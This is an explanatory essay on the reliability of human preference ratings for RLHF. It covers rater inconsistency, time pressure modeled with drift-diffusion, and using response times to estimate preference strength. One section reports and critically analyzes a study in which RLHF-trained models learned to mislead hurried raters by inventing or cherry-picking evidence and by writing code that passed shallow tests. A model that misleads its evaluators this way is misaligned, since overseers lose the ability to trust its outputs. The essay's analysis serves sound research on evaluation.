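Raters with a kappa of 0.4 may still be fairly accurate. If chance agreement is 50%, this kappa means that two raters agree on 70% of pairs. If every pair has one right answer and each rater is independently right with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.7, which gives *p* = 0.82. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's raters. Under the same assumptions, these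 figures imply accuracies of about 75% and 84%.

But there may not be one right answer for every pair. Two raters who never make a mistake will also agree on 70% of pairs if they have different preferences on the other 30%. Only asking each rater the same questions again can distinguish different preferences from random errors. The table assumes that both raters make random errors at the same rate, independently of each other and from one occasion to the next.

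| Explanation for 70% agreement | Each rater's agreement with themselves | Pairs where they want different things |
|---|---|---|
| Only random errors | 70% | 0% |
| Some errors and some differences in values | 90% | 25% |
| Only differences in values | 100% | 30% |

Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were close to the pattern in the last row of the table. They scored the similarity of two texts from 1 to 5, and when they saw a pair again in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. But Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works with ordered scales and more than two raters, was only 0.33 between raters for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form.

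Stable disagreement can come from repeated mistakes as well as from different values. A rater who always misreads the maps the same way will look like someone with unusual priorities.

### Inconsistency in two public datasets

In most preference datasets, no rater judges the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which the same person rated similar items. The first, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and has 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. People scored the models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100.

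Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar prompts using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Inconsistent share for the median rater | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 points |

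These rates probably overstate the problem. In PRISM, the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, so people may have scored the other 71 differently because the answers differed. The 56.4% figure is even more doubtful, because it seems to come from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues use to check their results. Up to four models answered each opening prompt in PRISM, and pairing four answers in every possible way across 8,011 conversations gives about 48,000 pairs. Most of the pool is therefore probably different answers to the same prompt, which a rater with clear preferences should score differently.

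The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. Their detailed results imply that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" answers differed in the direction they expected.

The best evidence from PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model. The differences ranged from 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories:

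| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | An answer that just repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

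The inconsistency in these cases is real, but the categories are interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about its content, so their finding that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes is close to an assumption of the method. The rater may also have had a reason for changing the score, such as comparing the greeting with better or worse replies on the same screen. A rate of inconsistency can't be calculated from the 44 cases, because the analysis left out repeats with similar scores.

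For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at how wording affected ratings. They judged three of the seven pairs to be equivalent requests, yet in 16.7% of the responses to these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

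A 100-point gap is hard to justify, but the two requests may not be fully equivalent. Raters gave the first an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, so as a group they saw a difference that the one researcher who classified the pairs didn't. Among the four pairs where one prompt should have been worse, 7.9% of answers reversed the expected order by more than 15 points. A subtle difference in meaning is less likely to explain those reversals, though people could still disagree about some of the expected orders.

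### How inconsistency relates to harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters tend to rate prompts as less harmful. When they split the PluriHarms raters in half by consistency, the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. If they are right, the errors of inconsistent raters are partly systematic.

However, this comparison uses an inconsistency ratio, which measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, rather than across repeated or reworded questions. Ghafouri and colleagues divide this variance by the variance they would expect from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme helps little in predicting how the person will rate it.

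A careful rater can have a high ratio. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from mild to severe. One rater scores them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 50 and 800, so if random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of 900, the ratios are 0.06 and 0.89. By this measure the second rater is far more inconsistent, and also gives a lower average score, even though both raters rank the prompts in the same order. The 13-point gap may therefore be partly a difference between people who treat a whole theme as harmful and people who distinguish between mild and severe cases.

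The paper's most striking claim, that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, relies on the same ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

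Some of those 17 labels might also have flipped if half the raters had been removed at random. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, for which a majority of five can easily change, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels flip under random removal. They also didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, so their results don't show whether filtering would improve one.

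### Other explanations for the inconsistency

Inattention is the simplest alternative explanation for inconsistent ratings, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the content and wording of the prompt. Still, someone can pass an attention check and then rush through rating a greeting such as "Hi there!" The data don't distinguish this kind of lapse from a non-attitude, where the rater has no real opinion. Shorter sessions might prevent lapses, but they won't fix non-attitudes.

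Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the noise, for example by estimating how reliable each rater and each question is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but reply that a model with a single noise scale can't distinguish an uninformative answer from one that is informative only while the wording stays the same. This distinction matters most when the city can still change its questions, because it should drop a question nobody has a view on but rewrite one whose answers depend on the wording. Once the data is collected, the city may only be able to discount unreliable answers in either case.

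The city would have trouble screening out inconsistent people in advance, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio, and raters didn't fall into a good group and a bad group. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect finished models. Their evidence justifies including a few repeated questions in any new dataset, but not assuming that a fifth of existing labels are wrong.

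### Raters who consistently answer a different question

A rater can pass every consistency check and still give the wrong information. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people.

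Suppose a developer wants to know which answers are more informative, but a rater always chooses the more comforting one. The rater makes the same choice when a pair is repeated or its order changes. If the question is reworded as "Which answer assists the user more?", the rater still takes it to mean "more comforting". Because the rater ranks all the answers by a single standard, the choices contain no cycles and the answers to related questions agree. The checks compare the rater's answers only with each other, not with the question the developer meant to ask. A scheme that gives consistent raters more weight would therefore favor this rater.

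Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria, and testing whether particular questions work differently for different groups of people. It takes less work to write a few pairs for which different readings of a criterion lead to opposite answers. If the city asks which plan is "safer", it could pair a plan that has frequent shallow floods and no expected deaths with one that floods rarely but would probably kill several people. A rater who picks the second plan may be reading "safer" as "less likely to flood". The city should ask the rater about this before concluding that they care less about deaths, and it may only need to replace "safer" with "fewer expected deaths".

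## What time limits do to ratings

Raters are often short of time, because they are paid per answer or have a clock on the screen. Hurrying makes their answers more random, which collecting more ratings can average out. But hurried raters may also start to judge by whatever is quickest to see, such as a plan's length or layout. More ratings won't correct that, because hurried raters tend to make the same mistake.

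### How a hurried rater decides

Psychologist Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a build-up of noisy evidence. *Decomposing the effects of context valence and feedback information* gives the standard equation. In each short interval *dt*, the evidence for plan A over plan B changes by *v·dt* plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation √*dt*. The evidence starts at 0, and the rater picks A if it reaches an upper boundary, *b*, or B if it reaches −*b*.

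The drift *v* is the difference in reward between the plans, and *b* is how much evidence the rater waits for. If *v* is positive, A is the better plan, and

$$P(\text{picks the better plan}) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The table uses *v* = 0.5. The unit of time is arbitrary, and for long plans it might be a minute.

| Boundary *b* | Picks the better plan | Mean time |
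|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 1.91 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.43 |

A rater who lowers the boundary from 1.5 to 0.5 answers almost eight times as fast, but is right 62% of the time instead of 82%. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* explains that instructions to be fast or accurate can move the boundary, while task difficulty affects the drift.

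These formulas leave out the time it takes to read the plans and press a button. They also assume a constant drift, which is more plausible for choosing a snack than for reading a 20-page flood plan.

### Equal and unequal haste

The formula for picking the better plan is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2*b*. If every rater lowers the boundary from 1.5 to 0.5 on every pair, β falls from 3 to 1. A learner that assumes β is 1 throughout will infer reward gaps a third as large as before. The order of the plans and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same.

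Equal haste therefore reduces only the precision of the city's results, which the city can restore by adding raters. With *v* = 0.5, a majority of 5 careful raters picks the better plan about 95% of the time, and it takes about 43 hurried raters to do as well. The total decision time is similar, at 9.5 units for the careful raters and 10.5 for the hurried ones. But all 43 also have to read the plans, so using hurried raters takes much more time overall when reading takes much longer than deciding.

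Haste does more harm when raters rush some comparisons more than others. Suppose some of the city's pairs are short plans that differ only in how many homes stay dry, and others are long plans that differ only in whether ambulances can reach the hospital. In both cases the better plan is worth 1 point more. Raters take their time over the short plans (*b* = 1.5) and pick the better one 95% of the time. They rush the long plans (*b* = 0.5) and pick the better one 73% of the time. A fit with a single β gives a gap of 3 for dry homes and 1 for hospital access, so the city wrongly concludes that dry homes matter three times as much, and collecting more ratings would only make it more confident.

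A fixed time limit can by itself make raters hurry more on close pairs than on easy ones. With *b* at 1.5, a close pair with a reward gap of 0.5 takes 1.9 units of time on average, and an easy pair with a gap of 2 takes 0.75. A limit of 1 unit would cut off about 68% of decisions on the close pair and 21% on the easy one. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *Voting under time pressure*, give this as a reason to avoid fixed limits, along with the large differences in how fast people decide. If raters respond to the limit by lowering *b* to 0.5 on the close pair only, the fitted gaps are 0.5 and 6, a ratio of 12 instead of the true 4.

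It is unclear whether people lower the boundary on hard choices. An earlier study with a 750-millisecond deadline concluded that they do, but *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* reexamined that evidence and attributed the apparent lowering to a misspecified model.

Dropping late answers creates another bias, because people with strong preferences tend to answer sooner. Suppose 10 riverside residents strongly prefer evacuation and all answer in time, while 20 other residents mildly prefer sandbags and half of them run out of time. The remaining answers split 10 to 10, although the residents prefer sandbags 20 to 10. The city should at least record who ran out of time and on which pairs.

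### When haste changes what raters judge by

So far, a hurried rater has used the same evidence as a careful one, only less of it. The drift-diffusion model can also represent a rater who leans towards one plan before weighing any evidence. Suppose two plans are equally good, but one is longer, and its length gives it a head start of 0.2. The chance of picking the longer plan is (0.2 + *b*) / (2*b*), which is 57% for a careful rater with *b* = 1.5 and 70% for a hurried one with *b* = 0.5. The same initial bias affects the hurried rater more because they have less time to overcome it.

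Some features also take longer to notice than others. Sullivan and Huettel (2021) extend the model by estimating a separate drift for each of two attributes at each point in time. In the city's case, suppose plan A's polished layout adds 0.5 per minute to the evidence for A from the start. Plan B protects more homes, which subtracts 1 per minute from it, but only after the first minute, when the rater reaches the flood maps. If raters pick whichever plan is ahead at the deadline, 69% pick A after one minute and 31% after four. With a one-minute limit, a large panel would almost certainly choose the worse plan.

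*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Length can mislead even experts. The attorneys in JudgmentBench often preferred a longer but weaker answer. No published experiment seems to vary the time limit and measure how much more raters favor length, polish or confidence, so the available evidence comes from other kinds of choices.

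### Laboratory choices under time pressure

Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, had people choose between foods under high and low time pressure. A seven-parameter version of the model closely matched both the choices and how long they took. Time pressure changed the height of the boundary, as the simple model would predict, but it also changed the noise in the drift. So a lower boundary alone doesn't fully describe how people choose in a hurry.

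In another experiment, people chose between payments of different sizes at different dates, and time pressure significantly reduced their bias towards the present. According to *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, the researchers, Lindner and Rose, attributed this to a change in attention, because people under time pressure focused more on the size of the payments than on their timing. This is good evidence that haste can change the weights people give to different features. It also shows that the direction of the change can be hard to guess, since one might expect hurried people to take the immediate payment.

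Time pressure can make people more sensitive to wording too. *Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses* found that shorter time limits made people take more risks when the options were described as losses, and fewer when they were described as gains. Earlier studies disagree, and some found that shorter limits made wording matter less. The short limit was one second in this experiment but up to a minute in some of the earlier ones, which may explain part of the disagreement. A city that gives its raters three minutes can't rely on either result.

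Hurried people may also fall back on habit. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, 99 people chose repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. Under time pressure, their choices depended less on the options' values, and they repeated earlier choices more often. A rater who did this might keep choosing the plan on the left. The city could detect this habit by showing some pairs in both orders.

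In one experiment in *Decision making*, people rated how pleasant various activities were and later chose which ones they would do. Hurried choices matched people's own earlier ratings better than unhurried ones. On a scale where 30 is chance and 50 means always choosing the more pleasant activity, people told to hurry scored 42.8, and people with time to decide scored 40.0. But the ratings covered only pleasantness, and people with more time may have also considered whether an activity was useful. If so, the hurried choices are better evidence of what people enjoy but worse evidence of what they would choose on reflection.

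### Voting under time pressure

Raters who know their ratings will decide which plan wins may have a reason to misstate their preferences. For example, a resident whose favorite plan is unpopular may vote for an acceptable rival to stop a worse plan from winning. Voting this way takes some thought, so time pressure might make people vote more honestly.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested this with 115 participants in groups of six. Each group chose among four options, and a table showed how much money each option would pay each kind of voter. In some rounds, voters started with a bonus of 30 points and lost one point per second until they voted. This cut the average voting time from 16.6 to 5.7 seconds. When people could vote for only one option, the share who voted for the option that paid them most rose from 63.5% to 71.5%. When they could approve as many options as they liked, which gives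 them little reason to vote strategically, time pressure had no significant effect.

The result for single votes is less certain when based on the preferences people stated later in the experiment instead of their payoffs, because the increase from 63.5% to 69.1% then narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Voters also didn't have to work out what they wanted, because the payoffs were on the screen. A hurried resident comparing two flood plans has less opportunity to find out which is better, as well as less opportunity to be strategic.

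Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani cite a 1974 study that is closer to the city's problem. Participants said how they would vote on real bills from the Washington State legislature, half of them liberal and half conservative. People under time pressure voted more conservatively, which the researchers attributed to too much information. If this also happens with flood plans, hurried raters might lean towards whatever the city already does.

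### Search results and the benefits of a limit

The best-known evidence for time limits comes from people who judge whether documents are relevant to a search. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reports that time limits improved the quality of crowd workers' judgments, and that quality was highest at 25–30 seconds per document. Workers in the United States and India graded news articles on a four-level scale. The researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with earlier assessors' labels.

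| Time to view the document | Answers per document | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 15 seconds | not stated | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Up to 30 seconds | not stated | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 6 seconds | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 50 seconds | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

A maximum time alone made little difference by this measure. The largest gain came when workers had to look at the document for exactly 30 seconds before answering. Without a limit, the median worker took 13 seconds, and three-quarters took less than 28. The 30-second rule therefore made most workers look longer than they otherwise would have, so the gain may have come from preventing rushed answers.

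A maximum time may still help a little. Without a limit, the fastest and slowest answers were the least accurate, and Maddalena and colleagues suggest that workers who took over 30 seconds were multitasking. The headline figure for the best time is also too precise. For US workers, kappa was 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25, 0.61 at 30 and 0.54 at 37.5, and this erratic pattern probably includes a good deal of noise.

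The tests with an exact time all used 150 seconds of viewing per document, so they also show how to divide a fixed amount of time. Five 30-second answers beat 25 six-second answers in both countries. One would expect this if raters use part of each viewing to find the relevant passage.

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) describes a similar laboratory study. Forty-eight people, nearly all students, each judged 120 documents with limits of 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

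| Limit | Average time | Accuracy | Relevant documents accepted | Irrelevant documents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 | 72% | 64% | 23% |

People with less time accepted significantly more irrelevant documents. They also accepted slightly more relevant ones, and since half of the documents were relevant, the two effects nearly canceled out. Accuracy barely changed, and Rahbariasl concludes that limits have little effect on quality. But if only 10% of the documents had been relevant, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 70% with the 15-second limit and 76% with the 60-second limit. Haste made people more likely to say yes, a systematic error that the overall accuracy didn't reveal. This would be a problem for the city if raters have to say whether each plan is acceptable and most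 of the plans are bad.

Giving people less to read worked better than giving them more time. Half of the tasks showed a paragraph-long excerpt, chosen by a program, instead of the full document. People took 10.6 seconds on average to judge an excerpt and 14.9 to judge a full document, and they were right 72% of the time with excerpts and 70% with full documents. With the 15-second limit, they ran out of time on 15% of the excerpts and 21% of the full documents. But the program might choose a poor excerpt, such as one from a flood plan that leaves out the plan's worst consequence.

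Time limits do more damage when people have to gather information themselves. *In a Hurry* (Allen, Beijen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 486 people searched the web for arguments about DNA cloning, with a limit of two, five or eight minutes, or no limit. Tighter limits considerably reduced their performance. It also cites a study of medical decisions in which using a search system improved accuracy by 32% with little time pressure, but by only 6% as the pressure increased. Comparing two flood plans is probably closer to these tasks than to judging a news article, because the rater has to find the important facts and then weigh them.

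### Persuasive answers and hurried raters

Haste could be especially harmful in RLHF, because training pushes a language model towards whatever raters approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers, and 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to test each one.

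After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but raters approved their work more often. On questions about the passages that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. For the programs, the equivalent rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence about the passages. Its programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed the raters' simple tests.

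The limits must have made checking difficult, because reading a whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes. But the limits were the same before and after training, and Wen and colleagues had no comparison group with more time, so their results don't show how much of the increase was due to haste. To measure that, they would have to give some raters three minutes and others half an hour, and show both groups answers from before and after training. The passage result also doesn't show what happens when a model learns from hurried ratings, because its reward model was trained on judgments from evaluators who had no time limit.

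Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a different objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passages. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward answers that sounded right. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

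Chandna and colleagues reran the training for one of the three setups, the one that used passages and a general-purpose reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose to over 70%, reversing the original result. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the model's reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't improve, but the original finding also depended on other details of the setup. They didn't repeat the human study or correct the other two setups, and they agree that the underlying risk is plausible.

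In their reply, Wen and colleagues say they made the reward models flawed on purpose. They withheld the passage because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer, and add that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. They also point out that they never told the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so.

The reply has some merit, since a rater with three minutes can't read the whole passage. But that rater can look up a quotation or search for a name, while the reward model had nothing to check against. The critique therefore weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces misleading models more than it weakens the findings about ratings. Raters with three minutes did accept many more wrong answers from the trained model, whatever caused it to write them. This gives the city a reason to be careful with plans written by a language model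 that was trained to win approval.

### Setting a limit by pilot

No single time limit suits every rating task, so the city should test several on its own plans. It could start by letting 20 or so raters work without a limit and recording how long they take. Allen and colleagues chose their limits in a similar way, by looking at earlier studies in which people without a limit took seven to ten minutes. The pilot could then go as follows:

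1. Collect pairs of plans with a reliable answer, for example from experts who had as long as they wanted. Include both short and long plans, and both close and easy pairs.
2. Add pairs that test for a preference for length, as described below.
3. Choose three limits, such as the times within which 25%, 50% and 90% of the untimed answers arrived.
4. Assign each rater at random to one of the limits or to no limit.
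5. Compare accuracy separately for each type of pair, and record how often raters run out of time.
6. Choose the shortest limit at which none of these results is clearly worse than with no limit.

The second step can borrow a design from *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested AI raters. It paired some answers with padded copies that had more words but no more substance, and paired other, complete answers with shortened versions. A rater who judges only by length picks the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while one who judges by quality picks it only when it is the complete answer. Three of the AI raters favored padding but also picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they recognized quality but were still biased towards length. With human raters, the city should check whether the preference for padding grows as the time limit gets tighter.

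Suppose the pilot produces the following invented results, with 300 answers behind each figure:

| Limit | Right on short plans | Right on long plans | Prefers the padded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 82% | 51% |
| 8 minutes | 84% | 81% | 52% |
| 4 minutes | 83% | 72% | 59% |
| 2 minutes | 75% | 61% | 67% |

The city should choose eight minutes. Four minutes looks adequate for short plans, but it makes raters less accurate on long ones, which would distort the fitted rewards. It also makes more raters prefer the padded copy. If the city wants to save time, it could test a four-minute limit for short plans only and check the preference for padding again. It would then have to estimate β separately for short and long plans, unless raters turn out to be equally reliable on both.

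If raters are right 82% of the time without a time limit, the city's pilot needs about 270 answers per time limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall in accuracy, and about 1,000 to detect a 5-point fall. These figures assume the answers are independent, so the city needs more if a few raters give most of them.

The city should also test a minimum viewing time, since this may be what helped in Maddalena and colleagues' study. Instead of a fixed limit, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used a bonus that shrinks with every second. This puts some pressure on even people who would finish well before a fixed limit, but it cut participants' time by two-thirds, which is far too much for raters who still have to read the plans.

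Whatever limit the city chooses, raters should be able to answer "I ran out of time" without losing pay, so that they don't have to guess. The city should also record exactly how long each answer took. A rater's speed may show how strongly they prefer one plan, but only if the city knows the rater's time limit.

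## Using response times to measure strength of preference

A pairwise preference shows which plan a rater likes better, but not by how much. Raters usually take longer to choose when they like two plans about equally, so their response times give some information about the strength of the preference, and a rating website can easily record them. But people also answer slowly because the plans are long, or because they are cautious or get interrupted.

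### Why a quick choice suggests a large gap

In the drift-diffusion model, a larger reward gap *v* usually brings the evidence to the boundary *b* sooner. If choosing plan A counts as +1 and choosing plan B as −1, the mean choice is tanh(*bv*). Dividing this by the earlier formula for the mean time gives a simple estimator:

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean response time}} = \frac{\tanh(bv)}{(b/v)\tanh(bv)} = \frac{v}{b}$$

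The table uses *b* = 1.5. Its first row matches the earlier figures for a careful rater.

| Reward gap *v* | Picks the better plan | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 0.635 | 1.905 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 0.905 | 1.358 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.746 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 99.999% | 1.000 | 0.375 | 2.67 |

Between the last two rows, the gap doubles from 2 to 4, which halves the mean response time but hardly changes the choices. The rater makes about one mistake in 400 answers when the gap is 2 and one in 160,000 when it is 4, so the city would need hundreds of answers to see any difference from choices alone.

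A single response time is weaker evidence. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. Based on time alone, an answer after 0.5 time units raises the probability of the larger gap to 75%, and an answer after 3 time units lowers it to 3%. However, the model makes speed and choice independent for a given pair and boundary, so a rater's quick answers to that pair are right exactly as often as the slow ones.

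Response times can also help determine the rationality parameter β, which choices alone don't determine. In this model, β is 2*b*, the log odds of the choices are 2*bv*, and the ratio in the table is *v*/*b*. In the table's first row, the log odds are 1.5 and the ratio is 0.33. Multiplying them gives 2*v*², so *v* = 0.5. Dividing the log odds by the ratio gives 2*b*², so *b* = 1.5 and β = 3.

### Finding the best option in a fixed time

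Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use the ratio in a bandit algorithm, which decides what to ask next from the answers so far. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they have a fixed amount of a person's time in which to find the best option. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Choose pairs that help separate the remaining options, and show them until the round's time runs out.
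2. For each pair, divide the mean choice by the mean decision time.
3. Fit the feature weights to these ratios by linear regression.
4. Drop the options with the lowest estimated rewards, and repeat until one is left.

Their formulas imply that response times help more when the gap is large. With *b* at 1.5 and a gap of 2, a learner that uses only choices needs about 34 times as many answers as one that also uses times to estimate the gap equally well. With a gap of 0.5, it needs only 1.4 times as many. A learner without times could ask mostly about close pairs, where choices are more informative, but the close pairs aren't known in advance, and people take longer to answer them.

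Li, Zhang and colleagues used three datasets of real choices and response times only to estimate each person's parameters. They then tested the algorithm on new answers simulated from the drift-diffusion model. Using response times consistently reduced the chance of picking the wrong option, but the test didn't check the model itself, so the size of this benefit depends on the model being right.

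### When each pair has one answer

The ratio needs several answers to the same pair, and a preference dataset for training a language model usually has only one. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, solve this with a loss function. If *z* is the choice (+1 or −1), *t* is the time, and *g* is the model's estimate of *v*/*b* for that pair, the learner minimizes the average of

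$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, t\, g^2 - z\, g$$

Suppose three raters answer the same question with +1 after 1 minute, +1 after 2 minutes and −1 after 3 minutes. The loss is lowest at *g* = (1 + 1 − 1) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 1/6, which is the mean choice divided by the mean time. If *g* comes from a formula or network with shared weights, answers about one pair can help estimate *g* for other pairs, so nobody has to answer the same pair twice.

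They applied this method to an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences from 100 choices and predicted 40 more, with an average error rate of 6%. Adding response times improved the predictions and made people appear more patient than their choices alone suggested.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead predict the mean time for each pair and use that prediction to fit the reward. Done naively, this passes on any error in the predicted times. If the prediction is 20% too long, the estimated gap is 17% too small. Their procedure corrects for most of this:

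1. Fit a rough reward model to the choices alone, giving an estimated gap $\tilde r$ for each pair.
2. Predict the mean response time $\hat t$ for each pair.
3. Fit the final gap *r* by minimizing the average of $\big(z - (t - \hat t)\,\tilde r - r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$.

The middle term adjusts for the difference between the actual and predicted times. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in $\tilde r$ and $\hat t$, so it is small if either is nearly right. With the same 20% error in the predicted time and a rough gap that is 10% too small, the final estimate is only 1.7% too small. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

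For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that their estimator's large-sample variance is never higher than that of a fit to choices alone. As rewards get larger, the variance of the choice-only fit grows exponentially, while their estimator's doesn't. They also prove error bounds for more flexible models, including neural networks, and report better results on synthetic and semi-synthetic tests, one of which used images. But they assume that all raters share one reward function, unless the features describe how the raters differ.

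### Ranking answers by speed

The method in *ResponseRank* needs a much weaker assumption, that faster answers tend to mean larger gaps within a group of similar comparisons. It uses only the order of the times:

1. Group the comparisons by rater, and by text length if that varies.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, and add a dummy comparison with a gap of 0 at the bottom.
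3. Train the reward model to make these rankings likely. The assumed rule fills each place in a ranking by a softmax over the gaps that remain.

For example, suppose an official answers three comparisons in 20, 50 and 90 seconds. If the reward model scores the chosen plans higher than the rejected ones by 2, 1 and 0.5 respectively, the ranking from fastest to slowest has a probability of 18%. If the differences are 0.5, 1 and 2, the probability is 3%. An official who took twice as long on every comparison would produce the same ranking. The dummy comparison trains the model to score chosen plans above rejected ones. With only one comparison in a group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

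With simulated raters and response times, this method matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% as many comparisons. The advantage was smallest when the times came from a drift-diffusion model, where accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7% on the full dataset. When the researchers shuffled those times, accuracy fell to 67.2%, so using uninformative times was worse than using none.

The researchers then used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers. It has 10,461 pairs of answers, each rated four times. They trained reward models with several signals of preference strength and tested the models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

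| Signal used to rank comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Strength stated by the rater | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Real response times did no better than a random order, and both did about five points worse than ignoring strength. On held-out MultiPref pairs, response times scored 72.4% and Bradley–Terry 70.9%, but a random order scored 72.2%, so the times probably contributed little there either.

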